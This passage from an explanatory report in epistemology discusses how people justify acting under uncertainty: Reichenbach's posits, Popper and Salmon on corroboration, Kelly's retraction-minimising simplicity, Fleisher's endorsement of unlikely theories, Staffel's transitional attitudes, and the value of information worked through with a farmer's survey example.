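Hans Reichenbach gave decisions a large role in his theory of knowledge, though he thought Neurath exaggerated their role in science. Pincock (2021), in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, describes how Reichenbach used decisions he called posits to defend induction, the practice of inferring what we have not observed from what we have. To posit a statement is to decide to treat it as true without knowing whether it is. For example, someone who bets on a horse posits that it will win.

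The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his problem as a dilemma. We cannot prove by logic alone that induction works, because the world could have been one where it didn't. And if we argue that induction works because it has worked so far, we are using induction to support itself.

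Reichenbach accepted that we cannot show induction will work, but he argued that we should use it because it will work if any method does. Suppose we want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. After m heads in n flips, his rule is to posit that the long-run share of heads is m/n, and to correct the posit as more flips come in. After 7 heads in 10 flips we posit 0.7, and after 640 in 1,000 we posit 0.64. If the share eventually settles at some value, our posits will get as close to it as we like and stay that close, because that is what settling means. If the share never settles, there is no value for any rule to find.

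He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a path with his stick. The man doesn't know whether the path leads out or over a precipice, but he follows it because he has no other way of getting out. Unlike Descartes's travellers, he checks every step, but this only protects him if he detects the precipice before he steps over it.

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, admits in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that most other philosophers were not persuaded. One difficulty is that many other rules also reach the right value eventually. For m heads in n flips, one such rule estimates the frequency of heads as (m + 2)/n instead of m/n. After 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 0.9 instead of 0.7, which would matter a great deal to a gambler. After 640 heads in 1,000 flips it gives 0.642 instead of 0.64. The gap keeps shrinking towards zero as the flips continue,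 so Reichenbach's argument supports both rules equally.

It also leaves open how long we will be wrong. A coin could land heads a million times and then tails forever. The long-run share of heads would then be 0, but Reichenbach's posit would be 1 after the millionth flip and would take another 99 million flips to fall to 0.01.

### Popper and the best-tested theory

The philosopher of science Karl Popper agreed with Hume and concluded that we should stop trying to justify our theories. He thought scientists should make bold conjectures, try hard to refute them and replace the ones that fail. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but he held that no number of white swans makes the claim any more probable. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, and meant only that it had done well so far.

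The method fails if people can always explain a refutation away. Frederick (2020) explains in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that Popper therefore let scientists rescue a theory from a contradiction only by making a change that also solved another problem.

Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, asked how anyone could use such theories to decide what to do. In his opening example, a physicist waiting for take-off predicts that a child's helium balloon will move forward when the plane accelerates. A stewardess bets him that it won't, and loses. Someone testing the theory that all loose objects move backwards learns something whichever way the balloon goes, but someone betting on the result needs to be right. Popper's defence of error as a way of learning works well for tests, but it doesn't help a person choose a bet.

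Suppose an engineer is choosing steel for a bridge, and every beam of a certain kind has so far carried ten tonnes. This fits the theory that such beams always will, but also the theory that they will carry ten tonnes until the end of the year and one tonne after that. Popper would reject the second theory as a pointless complication. But he also held that corroboration is a report on a theory's past performance and cannot be used to predict its future performance. Salmon, who was not asking for a guarantee, objected that this gives the engineer no reason to rely on the better-corroborated theory next year.

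John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied that a person who has to act should choose the better-corroborated theory because "he has nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the person could also flip a coin or take the theory that comes first alphabetically. If Watkins meant that these methods would be irrational, he was assuming what he needed to show. Popper himself replied that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answered that we could defend Chinese fortune cookies in the same way, because if Hume's sceptic is right and no method of prediction is rational, then none is more rational than fortune cookies.

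*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a defence of Popper, describes how engineers choose an aircraft design. They look for one that fits the aerodynamic theories that have best survived criticism, test parts in wind tunnels, and install a black box to find out what went wrong if something fails. The paper argues that all this is conjecture and criticism, and that Salmon finds it irrational only because he insists on justification. The account fairly describes how engineers improve aircraft over many flights. But passengers on tomorrow's flight want a reason to think it will stay up, and the black box can only help make later flights safer.

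Frederick, who also defends Popper's general approach, thinks Popper was wrong to say that we ought to act on the best-tested theory. Scientists who try to refute a theory are acting against it, and Popper encouraged them to. Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the day ruled it out, and Edison made an electric light that scientists had agreed was impossible. Frederick concludes that acting on the best-tested theory and acting against it are both rational. He adds that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can do so without jumping from a tenth-storey window. But we think jumping is a bad way to test the law because we expect the jumper to fall, and Frederick has given us no reason to expect that.

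Salmon seems to be right that Popper cannot explain why we should take the stairs. Nobody else has a generally accepted answer to Hume either, and in practice everyone assumes that the past is some guide to the future. If we grant that assumption, Popper's advice to rely on theories that have survived severe tests is good, because a false theory would probably have failed them.

### Ravens and retractions

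Learning theorists study the same approach mathematically. Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, asks which methods of answering a question are sure to reach the truth, and at what cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) introduces it with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether they are all black. She could follow a bold rule, a sceptical rule or a contrary rule, and would give these answers:

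| Ravens seen so far | Bold | Sceptical | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 black | All are black | No answer | Some are not black |
| 100 black | All are black | No answer | All are black |
| 100 black, then 1 white | Some are not black | Some are not black | Some are not black |
| Retractions | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If she follows the bold rule, she says that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't. If every raven she will ever see is black, she is right from the start. Otherwise, she changes her answer once, when she sees one that isn't black, and is right from then on. Either way, she reaches the truth with at most one retraction. But as James pointed out, we get no signal when we have found the right answer. If she has seen only black ravens, she can never be sure she is right, because the next one might be white.

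A sceptic who asserts only what the evidence proves never has to retract anything. But if all ravens are black, she will never conclude that they are unless she risks being wrong.

Salmon complained that reaching the truth in the long run is compatible with any foolishness in the short run. Learning theorists reply by counting how often a method retracts an answer. If an ornithologist responds to black ravens by predicting a white one, and only black ravens keep turning up, she must eventually switch to the answer that all ravens are black or risk being wrong forever. A white raven may then appear and make her switch back, so she will have given up a true answer for a false one before returning to it. The bold ornithologist, who says from the start that all ravens are black, can only retract a false answer for a true one.

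This supports generalising from black ravens, but not generalising early. An ornithologist could give no answer until she has seen 1,000 black ravens, then follow the bold rule, and she would still reach the truth with at most one retraction. The number of retractions doesn't measure any harm the wait might do her.

It is also not always enough to keep a belief until something refutes it. Suppose either all swans are white with a finite number of exceptions, or all are black with a finite number of exceptions. No run of black swans can refute the first claim, because they could all be exceptions, so someone who waits for a refutation may stay wrong forever. The encyclopedia suggests switching to the other claim once more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour. Under this rule, someone who has seen 300 white swans, believes the first claim, and then sees only black swans will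 change her mind at the 701st black one. If she had started with 30,000 white swans, she would need more than 70,000 black ones.

### Guessing ahead of the evidence

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University (not the Thomas Kelly mentioned earlier), extended this argument to questions with many possible answers. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he imagines a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit a finite number, but nobody knows how many or when the last will come. The task is to state the total.

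Suppose two particles have appeared. A cautious physicist says there will be two in total, and a bold one says three. No more appear for a long time. The bold physicist must eventually switch to two, because otherwise she will never be right if no more particles come. Then a third particle appears, and both physicists have to say three. The cautious physicist has now made one retraction and the bold one has made two. After that, each new particle can force either of them to retract again, so in the worst case the bold physicist never makes up the difference.

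Kelly compares her to a driver lost in a small town who ignores a resident's directions to the motorway. She tries the back roads, ends up on a mountain track and has to drive back past the resident to reach the motorway. The resident gives every driver the same directions without knowing where the driver lives, and those directions are still the best ones to give.

The particles stand for anything that may turn up late if it exists at all. For example, any finite set of slightly imprecise measurements that fits a straight line also fits a very gentle curve, and we may need much better instruments to detect the bend. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general result for such problems. He counts how many false answers an inquirer gives, how many answers she retracts and how late she retracts them. To minimise all three in the worst case, she may adopt only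 the simplest answer that fits the evidence, and must then keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. Descartes also told his travellers to keep going in the direction they had chosen, but Kelly's rule specifies when to change course.

The result is about worst cases, though. If the third particle had appeared the next morning, the bold physicist would have made no retractions and the cautious one would have made one. Kelly accepts that the cautious rule may not do better on average. Suppose the question is whether any particle will appear at all. The cautious physicist says no until she sees one. The bold physicist says yes for a week, changes to no if nothing has appeared, and changes back if something appears later. Their expected numbers of retractions depend on the chances:

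| Particle within the week | Particle later | No particle | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The bold physicist does better on average if a particle is more likely than not to appear within the week. So a person with good reason to expect something she hasn't yet seen may avoid a retraction by saying so early. If Peirce was right that people guess well about some subjects, those are the subjects where early guesses make sense. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson have extended the result to rivals who guess at random, and in that extension they do compare expected retractions.

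Sometimes it is best to give no answer. Suppose the machine emits two kinds of particle, and the physicist can hear one rattling inside but can't tell which kind it is. If she names a kind, she may have to take it back when the particle comes out. Kelly's rule is to wait, because neither answer is simpler than the other.

Some philosophers object that the number of retractions matters only for convenience and has nothing to do with truth. Kelly replies that scientists are right to disapprove of retracted papers, because a retraction openly shows that something went wrong. He adds that people draw further conclusions from a false belief while they hold it, and have to give those up too. But in his theory a retraction counts the same whether a physicist crosses out a number in her notebook or an engineer has to close a bridge.

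Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, turns Salmon's objection to Popper against Kelly. Suppose a new theory predicts that aircraft that are safe according to standard theory will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly can say that engineers who adopt the new theory risk an extra retraction, but he can't say that the standard theory is more likely to be right about tomorrow. Kelly could answer that nobody has shown this without assuming it, and that we should be content with the most direct route to the truth. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has shown it, but he does not think a theory of scientific method is adequate if it gives passengers no reason for confidence.

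Kelly's argument works for someone deciding what to investigate or publish next. But a passenger deciding whether to board needs to know the chance of a crash, and to estimate it she has to assume something about how the future resembles the past.

### What correction depends on

Each of these arguments depends on relevant evidence continuing to arrive. The bold ornithologist will find out that she is wrong only if someone eventually sees a raven that isn't black. If the only such ravens live on an island that nobody visits, she will go on believing that all ravens are black. What people do also affects what evidence they get. Clifford's farmer learned about his seed by sowing it. But if a bank's managers are wrong about people without a credit history and never lend to them, they will never find out how many would have repaid, and the error will persist.

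Evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. It is logically possible for a coin that usually lands heads to land tails a million times in a row. For statistical questions, learning theorists therefore require only that the chance of giving the right answer approach 100% as the evidence grows, even if it sometimes falls along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a method that has a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine in a trial of 1,000 patients but only 80% in a trial of 1,500, and reports that some common statistical methods are prone to such drops.

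Even if the truth is certain to come out, none of these arguments establishes when it will. A patient trying one treatment after another needs to find the right one while it can still help, and to survive the ones that fail. Anyone relying on correction should therefore ask how soon they would discover a mistake and how much harm it would have done by then.

### Checking one's own model

People can correct errors faster by saying in advance what they expect to happen. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for this in his essay *Blind Empiricism* (2017), which defends acting on your own model of how something works while checking it against what you observe. It argues against people who distrust theories so much that they prefer to just try things and see what happens.

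One startup founder wanted to show users a primitive version of a product as early as possible, reasoning that no battle plan survives contact with reality. The users didn't want it, and the founder was disheartened. Yudkowsky thought he could have predicted this, because the users already had better tools for the task. In his view the founder had learned very little, since anyone who had thought about what the users were trying to do would have expected them to refuse. He suggested predicting which parts of the product a friend would dislike, then asking the friend to try it and seeing whether the prediction was right. This advice fits Peirce's view that we learn from surprises, since a person who expects nothing in particular is hard to surprise.

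Yudkowsky cites some evidence that supports the people he disagrees with. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts with one overarching theory made worse forecasts than those who drew on many observations. In an experiment Yudkowsky also cites, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. A shopper would predict better by ignoring her plan and asking when she finished last year, which psychologists call taking the outside view.

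Yudkowsky accepts predicting from similar past cases for Christmas shopping, which is much the same every year. He thinks the method works badly for something new, because people can't agree on which past cases it resembles. One founder expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, although his product met quite a different need. Yudkowsky wanted him to estimate how many people would be better off with the product. That estimate could also be wrong, but the founder could check its assumptions one by one to find which were wrong.

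This is sensible advice, though the essay contains little evidence that people who follow it do better. Yudkowsky relies on three of his own conversations and calls his retelling of them unfair and biased. He also admits that the method works only for people who can quickly say "oops" and drop a belief when a prediction fails. If most people can't, he says, they may be better off without big theories. He would still rather see twenty people fail painfully until one of them learns this skill than have nobody learn it. That is easier to accept if each failure wastes a few months of a founder's work than if it also harms people who never agreed to take part.

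## Acting on a hypothesis without believing it

A startup founder can commit a year of her time and money to a product that she thinks will probably fail, because she would gain so much if it succeeded. Some philosophers similarly recommend acting on many ideas that people cannot yet justify, without believing them. They think we can choose which ideas to work on and which to take for granted, while letting the evidence determine what we believe.

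### Belief and acceptance

In 1989 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true when she thinks about it, and cannot produce that feeling at will. Someone who accepts a claim adopts a policy of using it as a premise when she decides what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. A barrister who suspects that her client is guilty can accept that he is innocent while she prepares his defence. She then asks who else had a key to the house and why a witness might have picked out the wrong man.

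Cohen also thought that people who accept premises commit themselves to the logical consequences they can see, but that feelings need not follow logic. In the ten-ticket lottery described earlier, a person may feel about each ticket that it will lose. But if she used all ten claims as premises, she would have to conclude that no ticket will win, and she knows that one will.

A person can also accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, as the American philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). In one of his examples, someone planning a building project has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages. Suppose her estimates of the cost run from £80,000 to £120,000, and she has £110,000. To be safe, she plans as if the bill will be £120,000, so she splits the work. But if a friend offered a prize for the closest guess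 at the final bill, she would say about £100,000. She believes the same things about the cost in both cases but reasons from a different premise in each.

Expected-utility theory can give the same advice. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the bill will exceed her savings. Running out of money halfway would cost her £80,000, and splitting the work costs an extra £5,000. Doing it all at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × £80,000 = £8,000, so she should split it. If she accepts the higher figure, she doesn't have to repeat this sum every time she orders timber. But she has to remember why she chose that figure, because if she also uses it to decide whether to build at all, she may give up a project that was worth doing at the likely cost.

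*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance is a kind of belief because it rests on belief. The planner's policy does rest on her beliefs that the bill might reach £120,000 and that running out of money would be bad. These beliefs explain why she plans for a £120,000 bill, but she can hold them without believing that she will get one.

### Endorsing an unlikely theory

Scientists often go further than the planner by defending their hypotheses in public for years. In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher imagines an entomologist called Ellie who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Tiny structures in the moth's wings bend and polarise light, which produces its brilliant colours. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to one another.

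Nobody has yet done behavioural studies of the signalling theory, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely. But few people are working on signalling, so she chooses to work on it. She gathers evidence for the theory, answers objections to it and sometimes asserts that it is true. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement and gives seven conditions for it. A researcher who endorses a theory in her field:

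1. is ready to assert it, or to express her commitment in some other way;
2. thinks she has an obligation to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. plans her research partly around it;
5. stays committed to it through setbacks;
6. does not know that it is false;
7. aims to help inquiry succeed by endorsing it.

Fleisher explains in *A Defense of Endorsement* that he now treats these conditions as typical of endorsement, not as strict requirements. He also allows that a person may both believe and endorse the same theory.

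An engineer who uses Newton's mechanics to design a bridge meets the third condition but not the sixth. She knows the theory is strictly false but uses it because it is accurate enough for bridges. In Cohen's terms, she accepts it, but she has no reason to defend it at conferences or to hope it turns out to be true.

Most philosophers think it irrational to believe a claim that you consider more likely false than true. Fleisher agrees, but he thinks Ellie can reasonably endorse the signalling theory even if she considers it probably false, because she has reasons to endorse it that are not evidence for it. A theory may be easy to test, or it may suggest new experiments, as Dalton's atomic theory did by comparing atoms to billiard balls. A researcher may have the right equipment for it or find it unusually exciting. And if everyone worked on the most likely theory, nobody would develop the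 alternatives (a later section examines this argument about groups). Fleisher first called such reasons "extrinsic epistemic reasons" and now calls them "inquisitive reasons".

Fleisher has to keep his list of reasons for endorsing a theory from including everything that might help inquiry. Suppose that Ellie would work near a good sandwich shop if she endorsed the signalling theory, and that she thinks better when she isn't hungry. The sandwiches would then help inquiry. Fleisher replies that a reason must also meet the standards of the field. He compares this to chess. A player might win by moving his rook so that his sleeve rides up and reveals a tattoo that frightens his opponent, but that isn't a chess reason for the move. The standard is rather vague, though. Fleisher counts a researcher's enthusiasm as a proper reason because it improves her work, but the sandwiches would also improve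 Ellie's work.

Fleisher also uses an example from the philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can win a grant from a religious organisation only if he comes to believe in God, and he would use the money to discover many truths. Fleisher thinks belief would still be irrational, but that the scientist might reasonably endorse theism instead. This seems to misread the example, because the scientist is a bad liar and would not get the money by endorsing something he doesn't believe.

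### Keeping a theory after bad results

Fleisher wants researchers to stick with a theory despite strong contrary evidence because such evidence is sometimes misleading. If they dropped an expensive project at the first bad result, they would abandon some theories that deserved a longer trial.

He expresses this in a version of expected-utility theory. His researcher values truth, information, and the difference her own work makes to a project's chance of success. He then adds a condition called Inertia, under which endorsing a theory becomes worth much more to her once she has endorsed it.

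Suppose exactly one of the two moth theories is true, and Ellie's credence in signalling is 0.3. Endorsing signalling is worth 10 if it is true and 4 if it is false, since even a failed project would teach people something. Endorsing the warning theory, which already has plenty of supporters, is worth 6 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected values are:

- signalling: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 4) = 5.8
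- warning: (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8

Ellie should therefore endorse signalling. If a new study then lowers her credence in signalling to 0.05, its value falls to 4.3 and the value of warning rises to 5.8, so she should switch. But if Inertia adds 5 to the value of staying with signalling, the total is 9.3 and she should stay.

With a bonus of 5, she should stay however low her credence falls, because even at a credence of 0 staying would total 9 and switching 6. With a bonus of 1, the new study would be enough to make her switch. Fleisher requires the bonus to outweigh even large drops in probability, but doesn't say how to decide its size.

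Inertia is also hard to justify. If Ellie's credence of 0.05 is reasonable, it already allows for the chance that the new study is misleading. By now she may have a laboratory full of moths and know how to film them in polarised light, so another year on signalling might achieve more than a year learning something new. That is a good reason to continue, but Fleisher's formula already includes it in the difference her work makes. Inertia gives her a further reason to continue just because she has already committed herself.

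### Dogmatism, spinelessness and insincerity

Endorsement can therefore look like a licence for dogmatism. Fleisher can reply that Ellie is free to lower her credence while still defending the theory, so she can say how badly it is doing, whereas a dogmatist would deny that it was doing badly. Clifford would doubt that she could judge the evidence fairly after years of arguing for one side. The experiments later in this report on whether people let go of failed ideas are relevant to his doubt.

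Fleisher also says that researchers may not endorse a theory they know to be false, which he says rules out racist pseudoscience and the denial of human-caused climate change. He adds that moral reasons can override the case for endorsing a theory. But the condition, as he words it, depends on what the researcher knows. Knowing something requires believing it, so someone who sincerely doubts that people are warming the climate doesn't know that they are, and he meets the condition.

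Fleisher seems to mean what the field knows, which is a better test but hard to apply during a dispute. In the 1980s most doctors thought they knew that bacteria did not cause peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren pursued the bacterial theory anyway, and they were right. The doctors' belief was false, so it was not knowledge, but they could not have told that from their own point of view.

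The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson makes almost the opposite complaint, that endorsement is spineless. A philosopher might assert a theory in a conference talk and then say over drinks that she is only 40% confident in it. Jackson thinks people should stand by their central convictions, such as the wrongness of factory farming, in every setting.

Fleisher answers that people can believe some controversial claims. He thinks we can know that factory farming is wrong because we can see that the animals suffer, and that many who disagree are biased because they enjoy eating meat. When humility rules out belief, he thinks endorsement makes courage possible. He cites Marshall and Warren, who risked their careers for a theory that the evidence at the time did not favour. The example would help him more if they had doubted the theory themselves, because if they believed it all along, they showed the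 ordinary courage of acting on a belief.

Still, the philosopher at the bar has not changed her mind, since she would have said 40% before her talk too if someone had asked. Jackson's solution is to allow belief at a low credence, so the philosopher could say she believes the theory even though she thinks it is more likely false than true. Most people would find that stranger than what she actually said.

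Other critics think endorsement is insincere, because people who assert something normally present themselves as believing it. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher discusses the Oxford biologist Greger Larson, who argues that people domesticated dogs twice. Larson and his colleagues wrote that genetics and archaeology "reveal" this. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said seven out of ten, if he was being bold.

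Larson is a better example of asserting a claim without certainty than of endorsing an unlikely theory. On the threshold model described earlier, if a false belief would be twice as bad as a true one would be good, the threshold for belief is two thirds, so a person with a credence of 0.7 may believe the claim.

Fleisher defends such assertions by distinguishing two things researchers do when they assert a claim. A biologist who reports a DNA test result expects her colleagues to take her word for it, so she needs strong grounds. But if she then says that people domesticated dogs twice, she expects them to argue with her. They understand that she is defending a position, so she does not deceive them. Fleisher adds that sincerity doesn't always require belief. If I tell you to go home while wanting you to stay, I am insincere even if I believe you will go.

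This is convincing for specialists, but a newspaper reader who sees the same claim about dogs will probably take it as a report of what the biologist believes. Fleisher accepts that people may get confused, and he wants researchers to make the difference between internal debates and public statements more widely understood. Until they do, they can avoid misleading anyone by saying how confident they are when they speak to the public, as Larson did.

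The philosopher Zach Barnett has a different worry about sincerity. He thinks a philosopher's commitment should express how things seem to her, leaving aside what others think. A group can also benefit if its members report independent judgements, because their errors may then cancel out. Fleisher replies that a researcher can treat her own inclination as one reason to endorse a theory, and can report it separately when a group wants to combine its members' judgements.

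### Acting before the reasoning is finished

Ellie has weighed the evidence she has and is waiting for more. People also have to act when they have the evidence but have not finished thinking about it. Staffel's theory in *Unfinished business* (2025) distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people hold in the middle of reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which they reach as conclusions. She evaluates transitional attitudes by a standard of pro tem rationality and terminal attitudes by a standard of pro toto rationality.

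Julia Staffel introduced the distinction in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, where she describes a detective called Fletcher. A murderer has planted evidence to frame a man named Fred. When Fletcher first looks at the evidence, she becomes 90% confident that Fred is guilty. She then goes through the same evidence more carefully, notices details that don't fit and lowers her confidence to 2% because she now understands what the evidence means.

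Most theories of justification would count her early confidence as a mistake, because her evidence as a whole never supported it. But it was a sensible first impression. If she had instead started at 2% by inferring the opposite of whatever the evidence suggested, she would have reached the right number in an irrational way. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, therefore sets three conditions for a rational transitional attitude:

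- The person is using an acceptable method to settle the question.
- Her attitude fits the evidence she has considered so far and how thoroughly she has considered it.
- She holds the attitude because of that evidence and that thinking.

Staffel thinks we should usually wait for a conclusion before we act, but she makes exceptions. We can act early if this would do little harm whatever the answer turns out to be. While she is still thinking, Fletcher can stop Fred from destroying evidence, since this does him little harm if he is innocent. We may also have to act because we have run out of time or cannot finish the reasoning. Una, a logic student, is 80% confident that a formula is always true and wants to check it with a proof. Her exam is about to end, so she writes down the answer she has.

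Una still has to consider the stakes. If a right answer gains one mark and a wrong one loses nothing, she should answer. If a wrong answer loses five marks, her expected score is 0.8 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2, so she should leave the question blank.

Whether her 80% is transitional or terminal doesn't affect that calculation, but it matters when she has time left. Fletcher's 90% might change completely after another hour with the same file, so if Fred isn't about to flee, she has a good reason to wait before arresting him. If she had already examined everything thoroughly and was still at 90%, another hour would probably be wasted. The next section describes how decision theorists have tried to work out what such an hour is worth.

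People sometimes have to reopen a question they thought was closed. Staffel imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Claire works out that they owe $25 each, and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but neither of them can tell who made the mistake. Staffel says Claire should stop treating $25 as settled and redo the sum. In the meantime, she can hold a transitional attitude to both answers, which seems more sensible than ignoring Mallory or settling on a permanent compromise.

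It is harder to say when someone has reasoned for long enough. According to Staffel, people finish reasoning when they complete whatever procedure they are using. A less careful student might therefore stop after the truth table that left Una at 80%, and would then have a terminal attitude after the same amount of work. In *Humble Reasoning: When can I stop?* (abstract on PhilPeople), Staffel argues that a natural picture of humble reasoning leads to an infinite regress. Such a regress could start if a person had to check all her reasoning, because she would then have to check the checking too.

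Staffel originally thought that beliefs could not be transitional, because someone who believes an answer has settled the question. On that view, Fletcher could be 90% confident that Fred was guilty while she was still thinking, but could not reasonably believe it. This would leave little room for provisional beliefs in the middle of reasoning, though a person could still hold one afterwards and remain open to new evidence. Staffel has since reconsidered her view in a 2025 paper, *Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?*

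### Treating an idea as open to revision

In *Provisionality*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tsvibt (2023) calls an idea provisional when it is suitable to treat it as open to revision, whether or not anyone does treat it that way or ever revises it. Fletcher's first impression was provisional even if she was ready to arrest Fred on the spot. A man who goes back four times to check that he locked his front door has the opposite problem, because he keeps reopening a question he should treat as closed.

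An idea can be provisional for reasons other than doubt about whether it is true. A person with two contradictory beliefs should expect to revise at least one of them, however sure she is of both. Someone may also be using a concept that she doesn't fully understand yet. For example, Ellie might discover that some of the moths' signals attract mates and others drive away rivals, and that she needs a separate theory for each. She could not have inferred that possibility from her credence of 0.3 in "the colours are signals".

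tsvibt thinks some ideas are provisional by nature. If something becomes more complex as we come to understand it, we can never finish describing it.

One reader commented that almost everything is provisional but nobody could live with this in mind all the time, and suggested adding a single general reservation, "unless I'm wrong about everything". This reservation takes little effort, but it doesn't help a person decide what to check. The woman planning her building project would do better to remember that her figure for the roof is a guess and her figure for the windows is a written quote.

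The table sets out how the attitudes differ.

| Attitude | What makes it appropriate | How far it reaches | When a person must give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Enough evidence that the claim is true | All her reasoning and action | When the evidence no longer supports it |
| Credence | A good fit with the evidence | All her decisions, together with the stakes | She changes the number as the evidence changes |
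| Acceptance | Usefulness as a premise for some purpose | The task or context for which she adopted it | When the premise no longer serves that purpose |
| Endorsement | Evidence, together with the good that pursuing the theory would do for inquiry | Her field of research | When she learns that the theory is false, or other theories become better ones to endorse |
| Transitional attitude | A good fit with her reasoning so far, as part of an acceptable method | Mainly the reasoning in progress | When further reasoning changes it or she reaches a conclusion |

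### Whether endorsement can justify action outside research

Fleisher says it cannot. He thinks people should follow their beliefs and credences when they place bets, design bridges or advise governments, because their reasons for endorsing a theory may have little to do with whether it is true. Hardly anyone else is working on signalling, which gives Ellie a good reason to study it but won't help her win a bet about moths.

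Suppose a company wants to build a solar farm beside the moths' forest. Solar panels reflect polarised light, so they might confuse the moths if the signalling theory is true. Screens would cost 10 and would prevent damage worth 100 if the theory is true. At Ellie's credence of 0.3, the screens' expected benefit is 30, which exceeds their cost, so the authorities should require them even though she thinks the theory is probably false. If her credence falls to 0.05, the expected benefit is only 5 and the authorities should not require them. Ellie may go on endorsing the theory in both cases, but the authorities only need to know her credence.

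If she told them the moths were signalling, as she might at a conference, they could spend the money on the wrong thing. Fleisher's rule prevents this as long as she remembers which kind of conversation she is having.

The rule works less well when research itself affects other people. A doctor might endorse a new treatment that she thinks has only a 0.2 chance of being better than the old one, and want to try it on patients because nobody else is studying it. The trial is within her field, so none of the seven conditions requires her to set her endorsement aside. But the treatment will affect the patients, and what she hopes to learn does not make it any more likely to help them. She needs to weigh her credence and their risks before she starts, and to tell them the odds. Fleisher can agree, since he thinks moral reasons override the others.

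Outside research, people may also need to persist with a plan they doubt. A founder will never finish her product if she reconsiders the whole idea every morning. She can accept that it will sell when she decides what to build next, but use her real estimate of its chances when she decides whether to mortgage her house. She can also set a date to reconsider the whole project. If she has a family, they will want to know her real estimate too.

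## How decision theory prices further thought and evidence

Another hour with the case file is useful to Fletcher, the detective, only if it might change what she does. Decision theorists use this idea to define the value of information, which is how much better a person's choice would be, on average, if she first got more evidence or thought longer.

On one view, credences and stakes settle whether to act, wait or investigate, and it makes no difference whether the person also believes anything. Richard Jeffrey held this view and wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he explains that he counts as a Bayesian because he thinks people should choose whatever maximises expected utility, not because he thinks they must always update their credences by the usual rule.

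### The price of a survey

Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.7 that there is water under her field. Drilling a well is worth 100 to her if there is water and −50 if there isn't, and not drilling is worth 0. Drilling now has an expected utility of (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × −50) = 55, so she should drill if she has to decide today.

If she can wait, she might hire a surveyor. If the survey were never wrong, she would drill only when there was water, and her expected utility would be 0.7 × 100 = 70. The perfect survey is therefore worth 15 to her, and she should never pay more than that for evidence about the water.

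Real surveyors make mistakes, so suppose this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is water. The table shows the value of each choice multiplied by the chance of getting it.

| | Survey finds water (chance 0.66) | Survey finds none (chance 0.34) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 61.5 | −6.5 | 55 |
| Don't drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever is better | 61.5 | 0 | 61.5 |

The survey adds 6.5, all of it from the cases in which she decides not to drill.

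A survey that is right 80% of the time adds nothing, because she would drill whatever the result. If the survey found no water, her credence would drop from 0.7 to 0.37, which is still above the one-third threshold for drilling. A single survey has to be right more than about 82% of the time to be worth anything to her.

Two such surveys can still be worth buying together. If the surveyors make their mistakes independently and both find no water, her credence falls to about 0.13 and she should not drill. The pair adds 6.8, slightly more than the single better survey. People can miss this if they consider one piece of evidence at a time and reject each because it would not change their minds.

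She also has to subtract any loss from waiting. If her crops lose 10 in value before the surveyor arrives, the perfect survey is still worth waiting for, but the 90% survey is not.

The value of a perfect survey also depends on her credence. It is 2.5 at a credence of 0.95, 25 at 0.5 and about 33 at one third, where she is indifferent between drilling and not drilling. So evidence is worth most to people who are close to indifferent between their options, and these may not be the people least sure of the facts.

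### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational person's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both probabilities are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer to use the second.

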